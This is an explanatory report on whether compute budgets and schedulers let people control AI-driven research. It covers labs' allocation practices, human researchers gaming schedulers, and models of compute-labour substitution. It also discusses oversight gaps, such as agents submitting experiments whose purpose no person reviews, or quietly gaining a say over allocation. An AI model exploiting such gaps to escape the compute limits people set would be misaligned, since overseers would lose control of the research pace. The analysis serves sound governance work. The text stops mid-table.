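# Compute allocation as a means of human control over automated AI research

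## What does compute do in AI research, and how much of that research do AI agents now perform?

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that run AI systems. Engineers measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations a job takes). A company that builds large AI models needs compute to train them, test ideas for better ones, and run them for customers. Chips are expensive and the company's teams usually want more of them than it has, so someone has to allocate compute, which means deciding how much each project gets.

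Until recently, people did nearly all AI research. Research agents now do a growing part of it. These are AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps by writing code, launching experiments and analysing the results. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes that this trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that could design and develop its own successor, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

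If agents cannot make progress without chips, and people decide who gets the chips, people can slow or redirect the research even when they no longer write the code or follow every step.

### From an idea to a main training run

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change to a model's design that might let it learn more from the same text. Coming up with the idea uses no compute if the researcher is human, and writing the code uses almost none.

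The researcher then trains two small models, alike except for the change, and compares them on a set of test questions. This takes experiment compute, meaning compute used to test research ideas rather than for the final training run of a released model. One pair of models is rarely enough, because chance differences between runs can hide a small gain or look like one.

If the idea holds up, researchers test it at a larger scale, which takes more compute. They need the larger test because methods behave differently at different sizes. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage grows with training compute, so a test on small models alone would have underestimated it. A change can also look good on a small model but lose its advantage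 on a large one.

The ideas that hold up then go into a main training run, which produces a model for release. Epoch AI estimates that the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. To avoid discovering a bug partway through such a run, teams first do rehearsals, called "derisking runs", which use more experiment compute. Reinforcement learning (RL) training follows, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, and this stage has its own experiments.

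OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, describes much the same loop. It also lists writing evaluations, building infrastructure and catching unsafe behaviour during training. It warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, so a shortage of compute is one of several possible causes of delay.

### Agents draw on the same chips

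In the cycle above, a human researcher needs compute only to run the tests. When an agent replaces the researcher, coming up with the idea and writing the code also require compute, because the agent is a trained model that the company has to run. Inference compute is compute used to run a trained model, whether the model is answering customers or doing research.

AI agents and the experiments they run use the same pool of chips. A company can hire fifty more people without giving up any chips, but to run fifty thousand more agents it has to take chips from experiments, training or customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as useful only together, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and without researchers there are no ideas worth testing.

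A compute budget therefore now also limits how many agents a company can put to work on research, not just the experiments it can run. The limit on agents is loosening faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while their raw compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. If that continues, a company with a fixed share of the world's chips will be able to run more and more agents, and its research will more likely be held back by a shortage of compute for experiments than by a shortage of agents.

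The line between the two uses also depends partly on how companies classify their workloads. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every workload by type: research and development (R&D), external inference for customers, internal inference for the company's own use, or monitoring, such as a model that looks for misuse. An agent that spends an hour writing training code could plausibly count as R&D or as internal inference, so any published share of compute depends on how the company classified such work.

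### Where the compute goes

The most detailed public breakdown of a single company's compute spending is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which covers only 2024 and starts from press reports about the company's finances. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute. They also showed a $1 billion charge for research compute, a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over several years. Epoch assumed a spread of two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch added the two, for a total of $5 billion in R&D compute.

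Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, trial runs and models that OpenAI trained but didn't release. The largest of the final runs, for GPT-4.5, cost an estimated $400 million to $500 million, based on the middle of Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, days of training and hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The runs for GPT-4o and the other releases were much smaller.

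These numbers are rough. The spending figures include a projection for the last quarter of 2024, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, and the range for GPT-4.5 is wide. But even with the highest value for every input, GPT-4.5 comes to about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. Epoch finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, also put much more into experiments than into final runs. A rule that caps only the largest training runs would therefore not cover most of the compute that research uses.

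Epoch AI uses reported projections to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40. The dollar amounts go out of date quickly. As of November 2026, Epoch estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

In September 2026, Anthropic released a newer and differently built set of figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and "how compute is allocated". According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company included compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Compute could therefore be used for pacing, which means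 deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

In the single week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither share includes the compute used to serve customers. The 6% is a poor measure of how much effort goes into safety. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported.

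The 12% is even harder to interpret because an AI-driven project uses chips both to run the agents and to run the experiments they launch, and the share means something very different depending on which of these it includes. Treating it as only the compute used to run the agents would be a mistake.

### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of agent use inside a company. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and notes that many agents run at once, including subagents that other agents start.

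That month, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers OpenAI's follow-up report of 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day.

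At $2,400 a day, the median researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, compared with the roughly $350,000 that Epoch gives as typical pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI. List prices include a profit, so they somewhat overstate the cost of running the agents. Epoch's 2024 figures imply a margin of about half. Even at half price, the agents would cost $300,000 a year, nearly as much as a junior researcher.

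In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate at checking on training runs, but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the software that runs trained models.

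The agents' success rate has doubled since March, but some of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the mix changed during the year. As they learn what agents are good at, they will choose more suitable tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

Anthropic estimated that AI led about 26% of all its research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. Claude did not run any of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew up its list of work from about 15,000 tasks in internal records, weighted it by the human time involved, and had Claude models judge the degree of automation, so a model was partly grading its own family's contribution.

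None of these numbers measures research progress. An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful, and OpenAI's own researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record at OpenAI in August, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. Estimates of the overall acceleration exist, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the best known one, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's usage figures cover the inference that agents consume, but not the compute that their experiments use.

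### Two questions about control

Compute allocation gives people control over this research only if compute limits the pace of research and people control the compute. If agents could find large improvements with a handful of chips, strictly budgeting the rest would slow research very little. If compute does limit the pace but agents or a rival company decide where the chips go, the people in charge of the budget do not control that limit.

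OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for the pace of research and expects that it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. That is plausible because once agents write code in minutes, waiting for experiments takes up more of the total time. But OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks. If the main bottleneck turns out to be good judgment about which experiment to run, adding or removing chips will affect the pace of research less than it seems.

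OpenAI writes that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company did pause some training in 2026. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. That fraction is limited evidence of human control, because agents could gain a large say over compute allocation without changing it much. Deciding "where to allocate" belongs to the first phase in the list of research phases that OpenAI borrowed from Epoch AI, and such a decision might fill half a page while the code that follows from it fills thousands of pages.

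The people who decide how compute is allocated also work at different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A research director at OpenAI can refuse chips to a project there but has no say over what those providers rent to anyone else.

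## How does a company turn a compute budget into limits on experiments?

A compute budget is the amount of compute that a company grants to a team, project or agent over some period. Executives first agree on a number, and managers below them divide it further. The budget limits experiments only once software blocks a job from starting or stops one already running.

### Who divides the chips at OpenAI

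Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described how the company allocated compute in an interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the applications business, decided how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of research, Mark Chen, divided the research share. A small team then moved chips between projects, for instance when one wound down.

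Chen described how OpenAI divides the research share in the Core Memory podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They then communicate these priorities to a research staff of about 500 through the amount of compute each project gets. Chen said the hardest decisions are about the projects that OpenAI can't support for now, and that people are "very creative" in trying to make "backroom deals" for chips.

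Chen says exploratory research gets more compute than training the final model does, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. The ranking therefore probably allocates more compute than any decision about a single large training run does.

This control is coarse, though. Even if Chen and Pachocki spent a full 40-hour week on it, they would have only eight minutes per project, which may be enough to judge whether a project should get chips but not to check every experiment it will run.

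Brockman's account is a better guide to the levels at which OpenAI makes decisions about compute than to who makes them now, because some of the people have changed since 2025. Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (2026). Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). In October, Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, became head of OpenAI's compute and data centre units, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* (2026).

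### Jobs, queues and priorities

Below the managers, software takes over. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that builds open AI models, gave an unusually frank account of this part in October 2026. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* explains why the institute replaced its scheduler, the software that decides which waiting job gets which chips, and when. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.)

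About 150 researchers at Ai2 share thousands of Nvidia chips, grouped in clusters of 88 to 1,024. To run an experiment, a researcher submits a job, which is a program plus a request for a number of chips. At any moment, the requests add up to two to three times the supply, so half to two-thirds of the requested computing has to wait.

Each job in Ai2's old scheduler had a priority label, such as HIGH, and the scheduler started higher-priority jobs first. It could also preempt a job, which means stopping it partway through to free its chips for a more important one. Most long training jobs save their progress at intervals, so a preempted job can usually resume from its last save and lose only the work done since then.

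Researchers at Ai2 could exempt a job from preemption. To stop them from filling the cluster with exempt jobs, Ai2 gave each team a fixed quota of chips that such jobs could hold at once. Other jobs could exceed the quota by using idle chips, since the scheduler could always take those back.

### How researchers got around the rules

These rules worked badly. Researchers couldn't get chips quickly enough to debug their code, so some kept idle jobs running and connected to them when they needed a chip. Ai2 calls this "squatting". The idle jobs made the shortage worse, which gave other researchers more reason to do the same.

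The priority labels also stopped working. People could mark a job HIGH without penalty, and eventually the scheduler was starting only jobs with that label. Exempt jobs kept running on machines that needed repair, and the engineers on call spent most of their ticket time negotiating shutdown times with the jobs' owners.

Ai2 tried tighter control over who could set which priority, but that failed. It then gave important projects their own chips. That failed too, because a project's chips sat idle while its researchers prepared the next experiment and other teams waited.

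Computer scientists have long known that users game the rules for allocating machines. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, which Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues presented at a 2011 conference, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Because the company measured how busy the machines were rather than how much useful work they did, users added loops to their programs that did nothing except keep the processors running.

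The talk also describes a cloud provider that set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks, two stages of a common method for processing large amounts of data. Some users noticed that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in the slots meant for reduce tasks. A company that restricts AI research but not other uses of its chips could have the same problem, because teams could log their agents' coding time as internal inference.

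Users can distort a schedule with requests that look honest. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users have tasks that each need one processor and two gigabytes. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, when half the processors are still free. If the scheduler is designed to fill the hardware, a user can gain priority by claiming to need two processors per task, even though the second does nothing for the user's work, because 50 such tasks would use all the processors and memory.

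Ghodsi and colleagues look for rules under which nobody gains by lying about what they need, a property they call strategy-proofness. A fair-share rule has this property when users share only one kind of resource. Three users would each get a third of the chips, but if one wants only 20%, the other two get 40% each. Asking for more than a fair share doesn't get a user more, so users have no reason to exaggerate. An organisation can also give users different weights, so that two users with weights of one and two get a third and two-thirds of the chips.

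A fair-share rule removes the reason to exaggerate to the scheduler, but not the reason to exaggerate to the manager who sets the weights. Chen's "backroom deals" are about this second kind of exaggeration, and no scheduling rule can prevent them.

### Ai2's time budgets

Ai2's new system gives each project a time budget, which is a share of the cluster's chip-hours rather than a particular set of chips. Ai2 reasoned that it can't predict when teams will need chips, because that depends on how their experiments turn out, but that it can decide in advance which research matters more. It therefore asked its leaders to divide the chip-hours as investors would, according to each effort's likely impact.

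The shares follow the organisation's structure. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a summary from a Korean community of AI developers, repeats an example from Ai2 in which a research program gets 70% of the cluster and its manager gives half of that to one project. The project is then entitled to 35% of the cluster, however many jobs other projects have in the queue.

The scheduler then uses these shares to choose among waiting jobs. Fair-share schedulers generally favour whoever has received the least relative to their share. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* explains why it matters how far back the scheduler counts use. If two teams have equal priority and one constantly submits small jobs, the other may wait indefinitely to run a large one, because another small job fits whenever a few chips come free. A scheduler that tracks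 past use can detect that the first team has already had more than its share, and hold chips back for the large job.

Ai2 also introduced time-slicing. Each job is protected from preemption for a minimum time, after which the scheduler can stop it and give its chips to someone else. A researcher can no longer hold chips indefinitely by marking a job as exempt from preemption.

The most important change is that a job is now protected from preemption only if it draws on its project's budget. A researcher can still park an idle job, but doing so now uses up the team's own chip time.

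PyTorchKR reports that in a 30-day trial, teams received 98% of the chip time managers had promised them, and the lowest figure among 15 team allocations was 90%. Nine out of ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, down from two hours. Repairs that needed a person to step in fell by 74%, because jobs now leave a faulty machine automatically when their minimum time is up.

Jobs occupied 98% of available chip time both before and after the change, but the amount of useful work done may still have changed. A parked job counts as occupying a chip, so the earlier 98% included some chips that were doing nothing.

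This is one institute's before-and-after comparison over a single month. A different mix of jobs could explain some of the improvement, but is unlikely to explain a drop from two hours to 30 seconds. Under the new system, researchers who work interactively on a chip have protection for at most eight hours, which they find less convenient. Large jobs can also wait longer because free chips end up scattered in small groups, a problem Ai2 is still investigating.

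The trial provides good evidence that software can carry out a compute budget accurately, but it doesn't show whether the managers funded the right projects.

### What a 10% share buys

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and gives one project 10% of their time for a week. A week has 168 hours, so the chips provide 168,000 chip-hours and the project gets 16,800. If each experiment needs one chip for eight hours, the project can run 2,100 experiments. If each needs 80 chips for eight hours, it uses 640 chip-hours, and the project can run about 26.

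The example also shows why Ai2 divides time instead of chips. With 100 chips of its own, the project could run only one 80-chip experiment at a time. It would finish 21 experiments in the week, and the other 20 chips would be idle unless it had smaller jobs for them. With a time budget, the project can sometimes use 160 chips to run two experiments at once, and finish all 26.

A cut in the budget affects large experiments most. If the project's share fell from 10% to 1%, it could still run 210 small experiments, which is plenty for trying out ideas, but it could complete only two 80-chip runs. Since some methods show their advantage only at larger scale, a tight budget might leave researchers with many promising ideas and no way to find out which ones work at that scale.

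The project can often use more than the 10% limit assumed so far. NVIDIA's *Scheduler Configuration*, a guide to scheduling software, distinguishes between a guarantee, a weight and a maximum. A guarantee reserves a minimum number of chips for a group, and a weight determines how groups divide the rest. Only a maximum stops a group from using more when chips are free.

Companies have a good reason to let projects go over their share, because idle chips waste money. Runway, which makes AI models that generate video, gives its teams reserved quotas but lets other jobs borrow chips that the owners aren't using. When the owners want them back, the scheduler interrupts the borrowing jobs. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, report that this raised the utilization of Runway's chips by more than 20 percentage points.

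If a company cuts a project's guaranteed share of the cluster to 10% to slow that line of research, the project could still end up with 60% when half the cluster is idle and borrowing is allowed. This matters less at Ai2, because demand is two to three times supply, leaving little to borrow. To limit a project's share in all conditions, a company has to set a maximum and accept that some chips may sit idle.

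Even a strict maximum limits only the total compute a project can use. The scheduler requires a job's submitter, chip count and maximum run time, but not the experiment's purpose. The project in the example could use its 16,800 chip-hours to test whether a model deceives its users or to find a faster way to train the next model, and the jobs would look the same in the queue.

A company could require researchers to label each job with its purpose, and set a separate budget for each purpose. Researchers would then have the same reason to choose a convenient label as Ai2's researchers had to choose HIGH. Someone would have to check the labels against the code, which takes much more work than counting chip-hours.

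### Where people decide and where software does

People decide how compute is shared. Executives divide it between research and products, research leaders divide the research part among projects, and project managers may divide their projects' shares again. Researchers choose which experiments to submit. The scheduler then determines the order in which jobs start, which chips they use and when they must release them.

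Ai2's reform moved some decisions from people to software. Under the old system, an engineer sometimes had to ask a researcher about a job before shutting it down. This was tedious, but it meant a second person occasionally looked at what was running. Now such jobs end automatically. Ai2 describes the change as a shift from case-by-case arguments to a transparent budgeting process, so people make fewer decisions and make them earlier.

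If OpenAI's leaders ranked a project like the one above every one to two months, it could complete roughly 9,000 to 18,000 single-chip experiments between rankings. The leaders could cut its budget at the next ranking, but those experiments would already have been run.

Software can also change the top-level split of compute between products and research. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes how the company moves chips from its products to research when fewer customers are using the products. The company divides the week into five kinds of time window, such as weekday nights and weekend days, and computes a schedule for each in advance. The windows are broad because moving a machine takes 20 to 60 minutes. People designed this system, but nobody decides each night to give research more compute.

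People can still intervene, for example by halting a running job. Normally, though, only the researcher who submits an experiment has to think about its content. When a research agent designs and submits the experiment instead, it can run within its budget without any person having considered what it is for.

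## Can more AI labour make up for scarce compute?

A company can cut a project's experiment compute and still give the project more agents. Those agents might make up for some of the lost experiments by choosing the remaining ones better, catching bugs before experiments start or learning more from old results. If they do this well enough, the cut won't slow research much.

### A formula for the trade-off

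Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into an output. Most of the debate about compute and AI research uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Q = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Q is the amount of research done in a given time, K is experiment compute, and L is labour, human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Q = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

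Suppose σ is 0.5, the weights are equal, and today's compute, labour and output each equal 1. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Q = 2KL/(K + L). With compute fixed, doubling the labour raises output to 1.33. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98, but output stays below 2 however many agents the company adds.

If the company instead cuts compute to a fifth, output falls to a third, and even unlimited labour brings it back only to 0.4. With other elasticities, the same cut looks very different:

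| Elasticity (equal weights) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output after a fivefold compute cut | Labour needed to undo the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.33 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 10 | 0.45 | 5 times |
| 2 | 30 | 0.52 | 2.4 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, small changes in it greatly change the ceiling on output. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson cites economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy, which range from −1.2 to −0.15 (elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87). If compute and labour have equal weights, the ceiling rises from about 2 to about 100 across this range. Epoch AI used a ρ of −0.4, which gives a ceiling between 5 and 6. The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, γ. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 1/γ, so if compute had a weight of only 0.1, enough labour could speed research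 up almost tenfold.

People who agree that compute and labour are complements could still disagree about whether a fixed stock of chips limits research to two or a hundred times its present speed.

### What four companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

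They did not measure research output. They looked at how companies responded to prices, on the assumption that each company does its research as cheaply as it can. For such a company, the CES formula implies:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. A company with an elasticity σ of 2 would then use four times as much compute per worker, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 would use only 41% more. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how much compute per worker rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

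The baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If that estimate is right, a company could make up for a cut in compute with a moderate increase in labour.

Their other model uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is reasonably close in size to the company's largest training runs, so as those runs grow, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the ratio of research compute to training compute, which represents the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity then drops to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number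 of near-frontier experiments grows with it.

The two models give different results because they use different prices. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a unit of compute was falling, and when something gets cheaper, buyers spend a larger share of their budget on it if it can replace other things. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because frontier runs grew so quickly, and when something gets more expensive, buyers spend a larger share on it if they can't do without it. Which price matters depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, which spending data don't measure.

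The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of estimated training compute for every company and year, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, although the model is supposed to show how companies adjust that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024 gives final training runs a far smaller share of compute, so the ratio also depends heavily on what counts as training.

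The opposite results hold up under several checks. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, which is below 1 and so makes compute and labour complements. With equal weights on the two, 0.89 would still allow a speed-up of more than 300 times, so in practice it is much closer to the baseline result than to zero.

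More years of similar data might not help much, because wages, chip prices and the size of training runs each moved steadily in one direction, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the results inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but a company could make it cheaper by varying the number of agents instead of the number of people. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

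### How much compute past discoveries took

Another way to judge a compute limit is to ask which past discoveries it would have prevented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett estimated how many operations its experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

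Some famous ideas needed very little compute. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at its full rated speed could repeat them in about 11 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computing operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run. They could still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

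Barnett then simulated a cap on the total operations a researcher may use and a cap on hardware. Limiting operations to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would limiting hardware to eight H100s. Both caps are extremely strict by the standards of a company with tens of thousands of chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

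The simulation may overstate the effect of caps, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner. It may also understate the effect, because published papers leave out most failed attempts, and many don't include the later work that showed an idea still held up at a larger scale. The transformer took little compute to invent, but finding out how good it was required training bigger models. Barnett also counts each innovation equally. If the half that a cap rules out contains the most valuable ones, progress would fall by more than half.

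The compute needed for each innovation is also rising. Excluding innovations that used almost none, the compute used to develop each one grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 operations, or roughly 280,000 hours on one H100 at full rated speed. That would take about 16 weeks for a project with 10% of a 1,000-chip cluster, and more than three years for a project with 1%. Either project could repeat the transformer experiments within an afternoon.

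Barnett's result is therefore strong evidence that a compute cap would not reliably stop new ideas from appearing, but much weaker evidence about whether a company could use one to slow the testing of those ideas on large models.

### Why a cut slows automated research more

So far we have assumed that cutting compute leaves the amount of labour unchanged. This is reasonable for human researchers, who can keep working with less compute, but AI agents need compute to run, so a cut can also reduce the amount of labour.

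Suppose research output is L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labour and K is compute. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so its elasticity of substitution is 1. In a company staffed by people, a fivefold cut in compute divides output by 5^0.45, or about 2.1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, the amount of research work agents do per unit of compute. If agents do all the work, a fivefold cut in compute therefore removes four-fifths of the agents as well as four-fifths of the experiments. The lost labour reduces output by a factor of 5^0.55 and the lost experiments reduce it by a further factor of 5^0.45, for a total factor of 5.

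If AI does all the research labour, cutting compute to a fifth also cuts labour to a fifth. Any CES function then gives a fifth of the output, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. When people do the work and the weights are equal, the same cut in compute slows research by a factor of 1.9 if the elasticity is 2 and by a factor of 3 if it is 0.5. Full automation would therefore make the effect of a cut larger and less dependent on the elasticity, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

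A factor of 5 is the upper end, though, because agents that work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Losing four out of five therefore reduces their combined output by less than four-fifths, and the remaining agents think as fast and as well as before. An informal estimate from an online forum that accounts for this puts the slowdown from a fivefold cut at about 2 times with human researchers and 3.5 times with full automation. In that estimate, the output of parallel workers grows with roughly the square root of their number. With that penalty, the function above gives 3.2 instead of 5. The exponents in both calculations are educated guesses, so the increase from about 2 with human researchers to more than 3 with full automation is more trustworthy than either number.

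The larger slowdown occurs only if the budget covers compute for both experiments and agents' inference. If a company cuts experiment compute by a factor of five but not inference compute, labour stays constant and the slowdown is back to 2.1. A company that counts inference compute outside its research budget would lose much of the extra control that automation offers.

Research can also remain fast after a bigger slowdown. If full automation made research 20 times faster, a fivefold cut in compute would still leave it at least four times as fast as it was with human researchers. Companies are currently somewhere between the two cases, because people still supervise the agents and would stay if the chips were removed.

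### Learning more from fewer experiments

People who doubt that compute is a firm limit mostly argue that AI agents would use it better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, which adds up to 900 times as much thinking. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies.

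Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that tasks were already waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously. Even so, they estimated that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

Both ends of that range fit a CES function in which labour and compute are complements. With equal weights and 900 times the labour, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 2, and one of about 0.93 gives 20. A researcher can therefore believe that compute is the main bottleneck and still expect agents to speed up research a great deal. The scenario favours a larger speed-up, however, because it assumes that the agents don't take any chips from experiments. Forethought also found the five researchers through its own contacts, and considers their views most representative of people who expect fast progress.

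The researchers disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so agents that picked more of those would gain a lot. Another thought people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Several pointed to bugs, broadly defined to include experiments that work as planned but answer the wrong question. If agents noticed those in advance, the same compute would produce more knowledge.

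Agents could also run smaller experiments. According to the interviews, coding time usually limits these, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But results from small models can fail to carry over to larger ones. One researcher gave the example of training on human ratings of a model's answers, which works on GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. A lab with only enough compute for models the size of GPT-2 might have dropped the idea.

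In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence mixed on whether more AI labour can make up for scarce compute. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and more research could plausibly improve such predictions. Whitfill and Wu also allow for such extrapolation. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. In their model, though, this helps only once, and agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep loosening the compute limit.

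Agents could also move to work that needs little compute. One interviewee mentioned better prompts and "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps. A tight compute budget might therefore affect both the kind and the speed of agents' progress, and a company that watched only its large experiments could miss some of that progress.

### The "slow corporations" argument

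*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, approaches the question from the other direction. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
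| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

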